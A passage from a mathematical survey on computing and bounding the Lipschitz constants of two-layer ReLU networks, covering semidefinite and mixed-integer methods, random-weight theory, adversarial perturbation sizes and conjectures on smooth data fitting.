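for all vectors Δ and h, including combinations that no pair of inputs produces. For real pairs of inputs, the terms with multipliers are nonnegative, so the inequality implies |a·h| ≤ L‖Δ‖ and L is an upper bound.

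The condition is that a quadratic expression in Δ and h is never positive, or equivalently that a symmetric matrix with d + k rows has no positive eigenvalue. The entries of this matrix depend linearly on L² and the multipliers, so finding the smallest L is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem for which reliable solvers exist.

For |x₁|, the choice L = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 works. The left side becomes

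(h₁ + h₂)² + 2h₁(Δ₁ − h₁) + 2h₂(−Δ₁ − h₂) = Δ₁² − (Δ₁ − h₁ + h₂)²,

which is at most Δ₁² and hence at most ‖Δ‖². LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant here. In general, setting every multiplier to ‖a‖² gives back the product bound, and the multipliers can also make up for any rescaling of the neurons. LipSDP is thus never worse than the balanced product, and so never worse than the path norm.

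The semidefinite bound still leaves out the biases, so it cannot be lower than the longest subset sum. Adding constraints can bring it closer to that sum. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) adds inequalities that hold for ReLU but not for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1. On one small two-layer network, the standard constraints gave a bound of 1.2528 and the larger set gave a lower one. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana cite 2026 work by Kuang and colleagues on cases where semidefinite bounds fail.

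### Polynomial optimisation

Another approach keeps the biases and writes the Lipschitz constant as the maximum of a polynomial. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) develops it, and *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (2021) writes out the case of one hidden layer. The variables are an input x, a direction t of length at most 1, and a switch s_j for each neuron. The slope at x in the direction t is the polynomial

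a₁s₁(w₁·t) + … + a_ks_k(w_k·t).

The equation s_j(s_j − 1) = 0 forces each switch s_j to be 0 or 1, and the inequality (s_j − 1/2)(w_j·x + b_j) ≥ 0 makes it 1 when the neuron's input is positive and 0 when the input is negative. If a network is in general position, as almost every network is, it has no coinciding kinks and the maximum equals the Lipschitz constant.

The switches make this problem as hard as the original one, so the method relaxes it. It replaces every product of two variables with a new variable, collects the new variables in a matrix, and requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Every true solution yields such a matrix, so the maximum of the relaxed problem is an upper bound on the true maximum. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program called Shor's relaxation. For |x₁|, the bound is exactly 1.

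Allowing products of more than two variables makes the bound tighter, but the computation soon becomes too large. With 784 inputs and 20 neurons, Shor's relaxation uses a matrix with 1,589 rows, and the next full level uses one with about 1.26 million. Practical versions add only some of the higher-degree products. LiPopt, by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2019), exploits the missing connections in sparse networks. According to *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020), LiPopt bounds the constant on a chosen region and requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

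Restricting x to a region adds constraints to the problem. For the sphere, the equations ‖x‖² = 1 and x·t = 0 limit the maximum to slopes along the surface. Both are quadratic, so Shor's relaxation still applies, and 1.57 times its value is a guaranteed upper bound on the sphere constant.

### Exact solvers

Jordan and Dimakis compute the constant exactly with LipMIP, which hands the choice of switches to a mixed-integer solver. The inputs must lie in a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. On that region, the input of neuron j lies between some numbers l_j and u_j, and the constraints

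l_j(1 − s_j) ≤ w_j·x + b_j ≤ u_js_j

tie the switch s_j to its sign. For a two-layer network, the gradient is linear in the switches. Its ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm also fits into linear constraints with a few more switches, so LipMIP can handle ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances between inputs. The solver fixes some switches, bounds what the remaining ones can achieve, and discards every branch that cannot beat the best gradient found so far. If one stops it early, it still returns a valid upper bound. A neuron that is always on or always off in the region needs no switch, which is why small regions are easier.

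Euclidean distance leads to a quadratic objective instead. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) formulates such problems as mixed-integer programs with quadratic constraints. Bhowmick and D'Souza (2021), in *LipBaB*, split the input region into ever smaller parts and bound the gradient on each. Their upper bound falls with every step until it reaches the exact constant, for any p-norm. Splittgerber's *ExLipBaB* (2026) extends this method to every continuous piecewise-linear network, including those with learned piecewise-linear activations. Splittgerber recommends exact computation when one needs the constant only once, for instance to analyse the robustness of a network used on small, sensitive data sets, and for benchmarks that imitate such uses.

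Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of faster methods. One set of networks distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the region was a box around an image. Another set used synthetic data and had 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 neurons. The table gives average times and errors relative to the exact constant.

| Method | Type of result | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
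|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | Lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 69.2 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional switches | Upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | Estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | +99% |
| Product bound | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

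The comparison puts LipSDP, SeqLip and the product bound at a disadvantage because they are designed for Euclidean distance on the whole space, while the test used another norm and a limited region. The tested networks also have more than two layers. Still, exact computation took more than a minute on average with only 60 hidden neurons, and times varied widely between networks.

Exact solvers can be too slow when one needs the constant repeatedly. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) compared LipBaB with its own fast upper bound on networks for control problems. The fast bound took 0.2 seconds to compute. LipBaB took 0.5 seconds to return its first bound, which was on average 40% larger than the fast bound, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to improve on the fast bound.

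### Lower estimates from sampling

For any two points on the sphere, the change in output divided by the distance between them is a lower bound on the sphere constant. The length of the tangential gradient at any point away from the kinks is another. In high dimension, gradients give much better bounds than pairs. For |x₁| with d = 1,000, the tangential gradient at a typical random point has length 0.9995, while a typical random pair gives a ratio of only about 0.02, because the two points are about 1.41 apart and |x₁| is small at both.

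Bubeck and colleagues used the largest gradient norm at randomly drawn points as a proxy for the Lipschitz constant. On the sphere, only the norm of the tangential gradient gives a valid lower bound, because the norm of the full gradient can exceed the constant.

Sampling works for |x₁| because the function is almost equally steep at nearly every point, but it fails when the steep region is small. In the cap network, random points practically never land in a cap, so the sampled gradients are all 0. Sampling at the data points also fails, because the tangential gradient is 0 at the centre of a cap. Both methods estimate the sphere constant as 0 instead of 4.36.

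A local search can do better if it starts in the right place. From a point slightly off the centre of a cap, the slope along the surface increases towards the rim, and following that increase leads to 4.36. On the whole space, however, the gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each piece, so its length gives the search no direction, as Scaman and Virmaux point out. On the sphere the slope varies within a piece, but this variation doesn't show whether the next piece is steeper. One way around the problem is to move two points at once to increase the ratio of the difference in their outputs to the distance between them, since that ratio does change within a piece. Like any local search, this can stop at a merely local maximum.

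Scaman and Virmaux measured how far estimates can fall below the Lipschitz constant even with two inputs. For a ten-layer network, the largest gradient norm was 10.04 at 15,000 data points and 17.1 on a fine grid over the inputs. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts worse points to escape local maxima, reached only 5.77. Grids work well with up to about five inputs, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d.

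CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to account for the larger gradients that sampling misses. It samples gradients in batches near a given input, records the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fits a probability distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. The fitted upper end is its estimate of the local constant. In tests by Jordan and Dimakis, the estimate was 37% too low on digits and 28% too high on synthetic data, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. No extrapolation can detect a spike in the gradient norm that doesn't affect the samples.

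### A lower bound from the kinks

For ReLU networks on the sphere, one can avoid sampling by reading a lower bound directly off the weights. Shmalo first rewrites the network so that each kink belongs to only one neuron:

1. Write every neuron as α ReLU(u·x − t), where u has length 1. For a neuron with weights w, bias b and output weight a, this means α = a‖w‖, u = w/‖w‖ and t = −b/‖w‖.
2. If t is 1 or more, remove the neuron, which is off on the whole sphere. If t is −1 or less, it is on everywhere, so replace it by a linear function.
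3. If t is between −1 and 0, use ReLU(s) = s + ReLU(−s) to reverse the neuron's direction. This changes the sign of t and adds a linear function.
4. Merge all neurons that now share a kink, again reversing directions where necessary, and add up their coefficients. Drop any kink whose coefficients cancel.

The network is now a linear function plus a constant and a sum of terms α_j ReLU(u_j·x − t_j), with distinct kinks and every t_j at least 0 and below 1. If d is at least 3, its sphere constant satisfies

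L ≥ |α_j|√(1 − t_j²)/2 for every j,

because the slope changes by |α_j|√(1 − t_j²) across the kink and must therefore be at least half that on one side.

For |x₁|, both neurons have their kink at x₁ = 0. Since ReLU(−x₁) = ReLU(x₁) − x₁, they merge and the network becomes 2 ReLU(x₁) − x₁. It has a single kink with α = 2 and t = 0, so the lower bound is 2/2 = 1, which is the exact constant. Without merging, each neuron would give a bound of only 1/2. In other networks, skipping the merge gives false bounds. For example, 1,000 ReLU(x₁) − 1,000 ReLU(x₁) is zero everywhere, but the unmerged neurons would give a lower bound of 500.

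The kink bound works well in the cases where sampling fails. For the cap network it gives 2.18, half the true constant. Adding the distant spike 22,400 ReLU(u·x − 0.999) raises the bound to about 500, again half the true constant.

The kink bound is weak when a network becomes steep through many small kinks. The bias-free network y₁ReLU(x₁) + … + y_dReLU(x_d), with d = 10,000 and equally many labels of each sign, has sphere constant 100. Each of its kinks has coefficient 1 or −1, so the kink bound is only 1/2. The product bound is exact here, since ‖a‖ = 100 and ‖W‖_op = 1. For a linear function, the kink bound is 0 however steep the function is, because it has no kinks.

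If the rewritten network has no linear part, the kinks also limit how large L can be. Let M be the largest value of |α_j|√(1 − t_j²). Each term alone has a sphere constant of at most M, so L is at least M/2 and at most M times the number of kinks.

The condition d ≥ 3 is necessary. On the circle, a kink consists of two points, and other neurons can have kinks at the same points that cancel it. Shmalo constructs four neurons with kinks of any given size whose sum is arbitrarily flat.

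### The methods compared

In the table, exact values assume that the method runs to the end. The last column gives the result for |x₁|.

| Method | What it gives | Domain | Result for \|x₁\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| All linear pieces, full gradient | Exact value | Whole space | 1 |
| All linear pieces, tangential gradient | Exact T, hence L within a factor of 1.57 | Unit sphere | 1 |
| Path norm | Upper bound | Whole space | 2 |
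| Product bound | Upper bound | Whole space | 2 |
| SeqLip, all subsets | Upper bound | Whole space | 1 |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | Whole space | 1 |
| Shor's relaxation | Upper bound | Whole space or a chosen region | 1 |
| LipMIP | Exact value for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance | Bounded region with flat sides | 1 |
| LipBaB and ExLipBaB | Exact value for any p-norm | Chosen input region | 1 |
| Sampled tangential gradients | Lower bound | Unit sphere | Just under 1 |
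| CLEVER | Estimate without a guarantee | Neighbourhood of an input | About 1 |
| Kink bound | Lower bound | Unit sphere, d ≥ 3 | 1 |

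## The constant of two-layer networks with random weights

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a given network can be infeasible, but for a two-layer ReLU network with random weights, the constant is known from theory up to a constant factor. Training usually starts from random weights, so such results describe a network before training.

Random networks also help to locate the cause of adversarial examples. If most of them are easy to fool, the weakness can arise without training or unusual data. The concentration arguments of Shafahi and colleagues apply to every classifier, but only for certain distributions of inputs. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result for Euclidean distance that holds for any distribution of inputs, though only for most choices of weights.

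### The size of the constant

Geuchen and colleagues draw every entry of the hidden weight vectors w_j from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/k, and every output weight a_j from a standard Gaussian. The biases may have any distributions, as long as they are independent of each other and of the weights. This is a variant of He initialisation, a common way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks. Without biases, a neuron is active for half of all inputs, so the variance 2/k makes the hidden layer preserve the squared length of an input on average. For an input of length 1, the output is then roughly standard Gaussian and usually lies between −2 and 2.

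For this model, Geuchen and colleagues proved that the constant L on the whole space satisfies

L ≤ C√d with probability at least (1 − 2e^(−min(d,k)))(1 − 2e^(−c·max(d,k))),

L ≥ √d/(4√2) with probability at least (1 − 2e^(−ck))(1 − 2e^(−cd)),

where C and c are fixed positive numbers. When d and k are both large, L is therefore almost certainly of order √d, whatever the width.

The order of L does not depend on the width k because the hidden weights shrink as k grows. He initialisation has variance 2/d in the hidden layer and 2/k in the output layer. Without biases, this multiplies the function by √(2/d), so L is of order 1 and the outputs at unit inputs are of order 1/√d. The ratio of L to the size of the outputs, which matters for attacks, stays the same.

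### The lower bound

The proof uses the bound L ≥ ‖v‖/2, where v = a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k is the gradient with every neuron on. Once the output weights are fixed, each coordinate of v is Gaussian with variance 2‖a‖²/k. Since ‖a‖² is close to k, this variance is close to 2 and ‖v‖ is about √(2d), which gives a lower bound on L of about 0.71√d. The theorem has the smaller factor 1/(4√2) ≈ 0.18 because Geuchen and colleagues allow for the possibility that ‖a‖ and the length of the Gaussian vector could each be half as large as usual.

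A more direct approach is to calculate the gradient at one fixed input. Without biases, about half of the neurons are active at that input, and the sum of their vectors a_jw_j has length about √d. Geuchen and colleagues use this approach for deeper networks with symmetric biases. The bound ‖v‖/2 holds for any biases, but the direct approach fails for arbitrary ones because large negative biases can switch off every neuron at the chosen input.

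### The upper bound

The upper bound has to hold at every input at once. Suppose the hidden weights and biases are fixed and only the output weights a are random. The slope at x in the direction z is then a·Y, where Y is a list of k numbers. Its entry for neuron j is w_j·z if the neuron is on at x and 0 if it is off. For unit vectors z, the length of Y is at most ‖W‖_op, so each slope a·Y is Gaussian with standard deviation at most ‖W‖_op. The largest of M such slopes is rarely much above ‖W‖_op√(2 ln M). The upper bound therefore depends on how many substantially different lists Y the network can produce.

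One can bound L by first counting the regions on which the set of active neurons stays the same. For k > d + 2 there are at most (ek/(d + 1))^(d+1) of them. With d = 100 and k = 10,000, this is about 10^245, compared with 10^3,010 conceivable sets of active neurons. In any one region, the gradient has an expected length of at most about 14, and it exceeds this by t with probability at most exp(−t²/(2‖W‖_op²)), where ‖W‖_op is about 1.56. Adding these probabilities over all regions shows that L is almost certainly below about 70.

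This count gives a bound of order √(d ln(k/d)), which still grows slowly with the width. To remove the logarithm, Geuchen and colleagues use the fact that neighbouring regions have nearly the same active neurons and hence nearly the same lists Y. An input sorts the k points (w_j, b_j) into on and off by means of a hyperplane in d + 1 dimensions, which leaves little freedom however many points there are. As a result, at most

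(9‖W‖_op/ε)^(C′·min(d,k))

lists are enough to come within ε of every Y, where C′ is another fixed number. The width no longer enters except through min(d, k) and ‖W‖_op. Dudley's inequality, a standard tool for the maximum of many related Gaussian numbers, combines these counts over all scales ε and bounds L by a fixed multiple of ‖W‖_op√min(d, k). Since ‖W‖_op is about √2(1 + √(d/k)), the result is of order √d for narrow and wide networks alike.

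### Why the product bound fails here

The product bound ‖a‖ · ‖W‖_op is about √k · √2(1 + √(d/k)) = √2(√k + √d), so it grows with the width even though L does not. The table gives typical values for d = 100.

| Quantity | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the length of v (lower bound for any biases) | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Gradient at a fixed input, no biases (lower bound) | 10 | 10 |
| Counting regions (upper bound) | 70 | 80 |
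| Product bound | 156 | 1,430 |
| Path norm | 1,130 | 11,300 |

The product bound is tight only if the hidden layer can change its output in the direction of a. But W maps 100-dimensional inputs to lists of 10,000 numbers, so its outputs fill only a 100-dimensional subspace. A random vector a has length about 100, but its projection onto that subspace has length only about 10. ReLU replaces the subspace with a different one in each region, and 10^245 regions are far too few for any of these subspaces to come close to containing a.

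### From the whole space to the sphere

The theorem of Geuchen and colleagues concerns the whole space, so its lower bound need not hold on the sphere. For networks without biases, splitting the gradient recovers the lower bound. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) gives the calculation for inputs of length √d.

For a fixed point x on the unit sphere, each w_j is the sum of a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. These parts are independent because w_j is Gaussian. Only the part along x determines whether neuron j is active, and the tangential gradient is a weighted sum of the active neurons' perpendicular parts. Given the output weights and the set of active neurons, the tangential gradient is therefore a Gaussian vector in d − 1 dimensions. Each coordinate has variance 2/k times the sum of a_j² over the active neurons,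 which is close to 1. The gradient's length is therefore about √(d − 1), or 9.95 for d = 100.

The radial part of the gradient has length |f(x)|, which is of order 1, so removing it barely changes the gradient's length. The sphere constant lies between the length of the tangential gradient at x and the whole-space constant, so it is also of order √d.

Random networks are not unusually steep for functions with the same variance. For large d and k, the variance of their output over the sphere is about 0.68. When d = 100, the inequality Var f ≤ L²/(d − 1) implies that any function with this variance has a sphere constant of at least √(0.68 × 99) ≈ 8.2.

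The lower bound on the sphere can fail if the network has biases. Suppose d = 100, k = 10,000 and every bias is −1. The hidden weight vectors have length about 0.14, so w_j·x never comes near 1 on the sphere and every neuron is off. The network is therefore constant on the sphere and its Lipschitz constant there is 0, while its Lipschitz constant on the whole space is still at least about 7. The bound still holds if the biases have a symmetric distribution, because about half of the neurons are then on at any fixed x and the calculation of the tangential gradient does not change.

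### How far an attacker has to move

If the output at x is of order 1 and the gradient has length √d, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is of order 1/√d, should bring the output to 0. A step twice as long should flip its sign. The first step typically has length about 0.07 for d = 100, and below 0.002 for colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels scaled to length 1.

The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays nearly the same as x moves. Turning x by an angle θ switches a given neuron on or off with probability θ/π. The vectors a_jw_j of the switched neurons add up to a change in the gradient of length about √(2dθ/π), which is a fraction √(2θ/π) of the gradient's length. For θ = 1/√d, this fraction is 25% when d = 100 and 8% when d = 10,000. In high dimension, the network is therefore almost linear over the distance the attacker needs, even though it has thousands of kinks.

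This calculation assumes that the direction is chosen independently of the weights. An attacker follows the gradient, which depends on all the weights, and most of the work in the rigorous proofs deals with this dependence. Daniely and Schacham showed that for narrow networks the gradient's norm stays large throughout a ball around x, so following the gradient must eventually flip the output's sign. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that for much wider networks the gradient barely changes in such a ball, and that one step is enough. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended this to any fixed number of layers. For two layers, their theorem also covers widths close to d, which the two earlier results had left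 open.

All these proofs require an upper limit on the network's width because they control the gradient in every direction around x. Montanari and Wu control it only along the line the attacker follows, so they need no such limit. Their theorem therefore rules out the possibility that exponentially wide networks are safer.

| Theorem | Widths covered, for two layers | Activations | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
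| Daniely and Schacham | k grows, but k/d tends to 0 | ReLU | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, smooth case | log k much smaller than d | Nonconstant, with bounded slope and Lipschitz derivative | One gradient step |
| Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, ReLU case | From order d log² d to about exp(d^0.24) | ReLU | One gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | k and d each above a fixed power of the other's logarithm | ReLU | One gradient step |
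| Montanari and Wu | Any k that tends to infinity with d | Nonconstant and continuous; derivative continuous almost everywhere and of at most polynomial growth | One gradient step |

These networks have no biases. In each case, a perturbation of relative length 1/√d, up to constants or slowly growing factors, flips the sign of the output at a fixed input with high probability. For ReLU, the perturbed input can be rescaled to length 1 without changing the sign of the output, so the adversarial example can lie on the sphere.

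For activations other than ReLU, the length of the inputs matters. Montanari and Wu give the example ψ(t) = max(t − 1, 0). If the inputs are too short, no neuron reaches its threshold and small perturbations do not change the output, as in the network whose biases are all −1.

For ReLU networks, the attacker does not need the gradient at x. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues note that a step along v also works, and v is the same for every input. The slope along v is typically about √(d/2), so the step needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as one along the gradient.

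### Other ways of measuring the perturbation

For two-layer ReLU networks with arbitrary biases, Dirksen and colleagues showed that the constant in the ℓp norm is of order √d when p is between 1 and 2, and of order d^(1−1/p) when p is 2 or more. These bounds also concern the whole space.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant is of order d. In a network without biases, the d entries of the gradient at a typical input behave like standard Gaussian numbers, whose average absolute value is about 0.8. The slope for this norm is the sum of their absolute values, so it is about 0.8d. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers, scaled to length 1, changing every number by 0.0004 can move the output by about 1. This change to each number is about 2% of the size of a typical number in the image, 0.018.

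When p is at least 2, the gradient at a typical input is about as large as it is anywhere. For the ℓ1 norm, only the largest entry of the gradient counts. That entry is just under 3 at a typical input with d = 100, but its maximum over all inputs is of order √d, because the d coordinates of x leave enough freedom to activate mainly those neurons that push one chosen entry in the same direction.

### More layers

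For sufficiently wide ReLU networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues showed that the Euclidean constant is of order √(d ln(eh)), where h is the number of hidden layers. This expression is only 2.4 times as large for 100 hidden layers as for one. An earlier upper bound by Geuchen and colleagues grows exponentially with h. With Gaussian biases, Dirksen and colleagues proved an upper bound of order √d(√h + √(ln k)), but it is not known whether the constant grows that fast. For the smooth activation tanh, *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) gives an upper bound but no matching lower bound.

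Extreme depth removes the adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues considered ReLU networks with at least d³ hidden layers and a very large width. With probability at least 0.9, the outputs at any two points of the sphere differ by at most a fraction of order √(log d/d) of their size, so for large d the output has the same sign at every point. Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between inputs. Two perpendicular inputs are about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer and 60 degrees apart after two, and after enough layers the angle is close to zero.

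Yet the Lipschitz constant of these networks is not small. The results of Dirksen and colleagues imply that the gradient at a fixed input still has length of order √d, and almost all of it is tangent to the sphere. Since the output hardly varies, this slope can persist only for a distance of order √(log d)/d before it levels off or reverses. The output therefore changes steeply over very short distances, but never by enough to change the network's answer.

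## How smoothly a network of limited width can fit data

Before training, the width of a two-layer network hardly affects its Lipschitz constant. Width should matter far more once the network has to fit data. Bubeck and colleagues stated two conjectures about this for generic data, that is, n random points on the unit sphere with coin-flip labels. With high probability over the data:

1. Every network with k neurons that fits the n points has a sphere constant of at least c√(n/k).
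2. For every k from about n/d to about n, some network with k neurons fits the points with a sphere constant of at most C√(n/k).

Here c and C are positive numbers that do not depend on n, d or k. The lower bound holds for every Lipschitz activation and for weights of any size, so proving it requires ruling out every smoother fit. To prove the upper bound, it is enough to find, for each width, one network that fits the data with a small enough Lipschitz constant.

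For n = 10,000 points in d = 100 dimensions, the conjectures give these values, up to the factors c and C:

| Neurons k | Parameters | Parameters per data point | √(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,200 | 1 | 10 |
| 400 | 40,800 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 102,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1,020,000 | 102 | 1 |

Halving the Lipschitz constant requires four times as many neurons. The narrowest networks that can fit the data have k = n/d neurons and a constant of order √d. Reducing the constant to order 1 requires about one neuron per data point, which means about d times as many parameters as the narrowest networks have.

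### Fitting with about n/d neurons

Each data point imposes one equation, f(x_i) = y_i, and a network with k neurons has k(d + 2) parameters to satisfy them. Counting parameters suggests that a fit needs about n/d neurons. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1988 construction by Eric Baum for which n/d + 3 neurons suffice. It uses threshold neurons, which output 1 when their input is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. For any d points with the same label, there is a hyperplane that passes through all of them and, unless the data are specially arranged, through no other data point. Two threshold neurons can together output 1 on a thin slab around this hyperplane and 0 elsewhere. Repeating this until the slabs contain every point with the rarer label takes at most 103 neurons in the example.

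The paper extends the idea to ReLU and arbitrary real labels, using four neurons for every d points, or 400 in the example. Let u·x = b be the hyperplane through d chosen points, with u of length 1, and let v solve v·x_i = y_i at each of them. For a small δ, the pair of neurons

[ReLU((u + δv)·x − b) − ReLU(u·x − b)]/δ

gives 0 where u·x is clearly below b and v·x where it is clearly above. Lowering b slightly in this pair and subtracting a second pair with b slightly raised leaves v·x on a thin slab and 0 outside it. On the slab, the d chosen points get their labels.

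The resulting function is very steep, with a slope of about 1/δ in the narrow zone between the two sides, where only one neuron of a pair is on. No data point may fall into such a zone. For random points on the sphere, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues estimate that δ must therefore be of order 1/(n√d) or less, so the sphere constant is at least of order n√d. In the example, n√d is 100,000, while the second conjecture implies that 400 neurons can achieve a constant of order 5.

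A smoother network constructed in the same paper fits the labels approximately. For a fixed accuracy, it needs about n/d neurons up to logarithmic factors, and its total weight, the sum of |a_j|√(‖w_j‖² + b_j²), is of order √n up to similar factors. The total weight is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the constant is at most of that order. Ignoring these factors, the bound agrees with the conjectured √d when n is close to d, but for n = 10,000 and d = 100 it is 100 instead of 10.

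Choosing better weights cannot close that gap on its own, because on random data the total weight of every two-layer fit is at least of order √n, whatever the width. A network that confirms the second conjecture for large n must therefore have a Lipschitz constant much smaller than its total weight. This requires its neurons to be active in different regions of the sphere or to cancel one another, and a proof has to account for how they do this.

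### One neuron per data point

With no limit on width, the data alone determine how smooth a fit can be. Let L be the largest ratio of label difference to distance among the data points. Then

f(x) = the smallest of the values y_i + L‖x − x_i‖

passes through every data point and has Lipschitz constant L. No other data point can undercut y_i at x_i, because that would require a steeper pair than L allows. In the example, the closest pair of points with opposite labels is about 1 apart, so L is about 2, and no function can fit these data with a smaller constant.

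Bubeck and Sellke give a more explicit fit, a sum of n bumps. Each bump is a function of ‖x − x_i‖ that equals y_i at the data point x_i and falls to zero at distance 1. Such a function is not in general a two-layer network, but on the unit sphere ‖x − x_i‖² = 2 − 2x_i·x, so each bump depends only on the dot product x_i·x, as a neuron does. Replacing the bumps with ReLU neurons leads to the cap network of Bubeck and colleagues, which has one neuron per data point and a sphere constant of 4.36.

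The threshold 0.9 in that network is convenient but not optimal. A neuron that is on for x_i·x > t and reaches height 1 at x_i has sphere constant √((1 + t)/(1 − t)). Lowering t reduces this constant but widens the caps, which must stay disjoint. In the example, the largest dot product between two data points is slightly above 0.5, so t can be as low as about 0.88. The constant is then about 4, twice the smallest value any function could achieve.

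Shmalo uses the threshold 3/4 and two ReLU neurons per data point:

4y_i [ReLU(x_i·x − 3/4) − ReLU(x_i·x − 1)].

If |x_i·x_j| ≤ 1/8 for every pair of data points, the caps are disjoint and this network of 2n neurons fits any labels between −1 and 1. Shmalo bounds the slope along the surface by √7 ≈ 2.65 and multiplies by π/2 to get a sphere constant below 5. As in the cap network, the factor π/2 is unnecessary, so the constant for labels of ±1 is exactly √7. The second neuron of each pair never switches on on the sphere, because x_i·x cannot exceed 1 there, so half of the neurons could be removed without changing the function on the sphere.

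The wider caps require more dimensions. For random points, the condition on the dot products holds with high probability once d exceeds a fixed multiple of log n, but this multiple is so large that n = 10,000 requires d to be about 2,000. In numerical tests with d = 2n and n from 100 to 800, the network reproduced the labels to within rounding error, and its measured slope was 2.646 at every size.

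These constructions settle the second conjecture for k = n. They also cover somewhat smaller widths if a partial fit is enough. Removing half of the caps leaves the Lipschitz constant unchanged, halves the number of neurons, and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1/2, which is still well below the noise level of 1. The hard cases are where k is a vanishing fraction of n.

### Several data points per neuron

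When n is below a fraction of d, a single neuron with the activation ψ(t) = t can fit all the points. It computes w·x, where w is the shortest vector with w·x_i = y_i for every i. If the points were perpendicular, w would be the sum of all y_i x_i and have length √n. Random points are not quite perpendicular, and for Gaussian data the length is close to √(n/(1 − n/d)). At n = d/2 this is √(2n), or 10 for 50 points in 100 dimensions. For 90 points in 100 dimensions, it is about 30.

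Two ReLU neurons can also compute a linear function, because ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x) = w·x. The Lipschitz constant is of order √n with one or two neurons, as the second conjecture predicts, and Dohmatob showed that no linear fit can improve on that order. The example has a hundred times as many points as dimensions, so linear functions are of no use there, and a sum of linear functions is still linear. Each neuron must instead output zero at the points that other neurons fit.

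Bubeck and colleagues gave each neuron a group of s = n/k data points and obtained a constant of order (n/k) log d. The idea is easiest to see for groups whose points all have the same label y. Let w_j be the shortest vector with w_j·x_i = 1 at every point of group j. It has length about √s. The neuron

2y ReLU(w_j·x − 1/2)

then outputs y at each of its own points. At any other data point, w_j·x_i has a typical size of √(s/d), so the neuron stays off at all of them if s is well below d/log n.

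One such neuron has a slope of about 2√s, which is the conjectured order √(n/k), but the slope can be larger where several neurons are on together. Suppose r neurons are on at x. Each has w_j·x > 1/2, so the sum of their weight vectors has length at least r/2. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their sum also has length about √(rs). Therefore r is at most about 4s, and the slope at x is at most about 2√(rs) ≤ 4s.

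Such points exist if s is well below √d and the network has enough neurons. One example is the point of the sphere in the direction of the sum of the weight vectors of slightly fewer than 4s neurons, half with each sign. All of these neurons are active there, and the slope along the surface is close to 4s. For groups of 25 points, the slope is close to 100, although each neuron on its own has a slope of only 10. A sharper analysis of the same network therefore cannot recover the rate √(n/k).

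For n = 10,000 and d = 100, the method barely reduces the width. Even if the threshold rises from 1/2 to 0.9, random groups can have at most about three points before some neuron switches on at a point outside its group. The network then needs more than 3,000 neurons, while the conjectured range begins at 100.

Polynomial activations can reach the conjectured rate at certain widths, but only with an approximate fit. For ψ(t) = t^q with q even, Bubeck and colleagues start from the function

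f(x) = y₁(x₁·x)^q + … + y_n(x_n·x)^q,

which uses one neuron per data point. The saving comes from rewriting it with fewer neurons. For q = 2, f(x) = xᵀMx, where M is the sum of all y_i x_i x_iᵀ. This is a symmetric matrix with d rows, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and f is a weighted sum of the squares of d dot products. A network of d neurons can compute it however many data points went into M.

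At x_i, the term for that point contributes exactly y_i, and the other terms add random noise with variance about 3n/d². With n = 1,000 and d = 100, the mean squared error is about 0.29. With n = 10,000 and the same d, the noise variance is about 3, which obscures the labels. The sphere constant is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M. It is roughly 4√(n/k), or about 13 for n = 1,000 and d = 100.

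Higher powers can fit more points. A tensor with q indices replaces the matrix M, and about d^(q−1) neurons are enough to compute f. The fit is good if n is a small fraction of d^q, and the Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/k) up to logarithmic factors. This construction covers only widths near certain powers of d, and it doesn't carry over to ReLU.

### Experiments with trained networks

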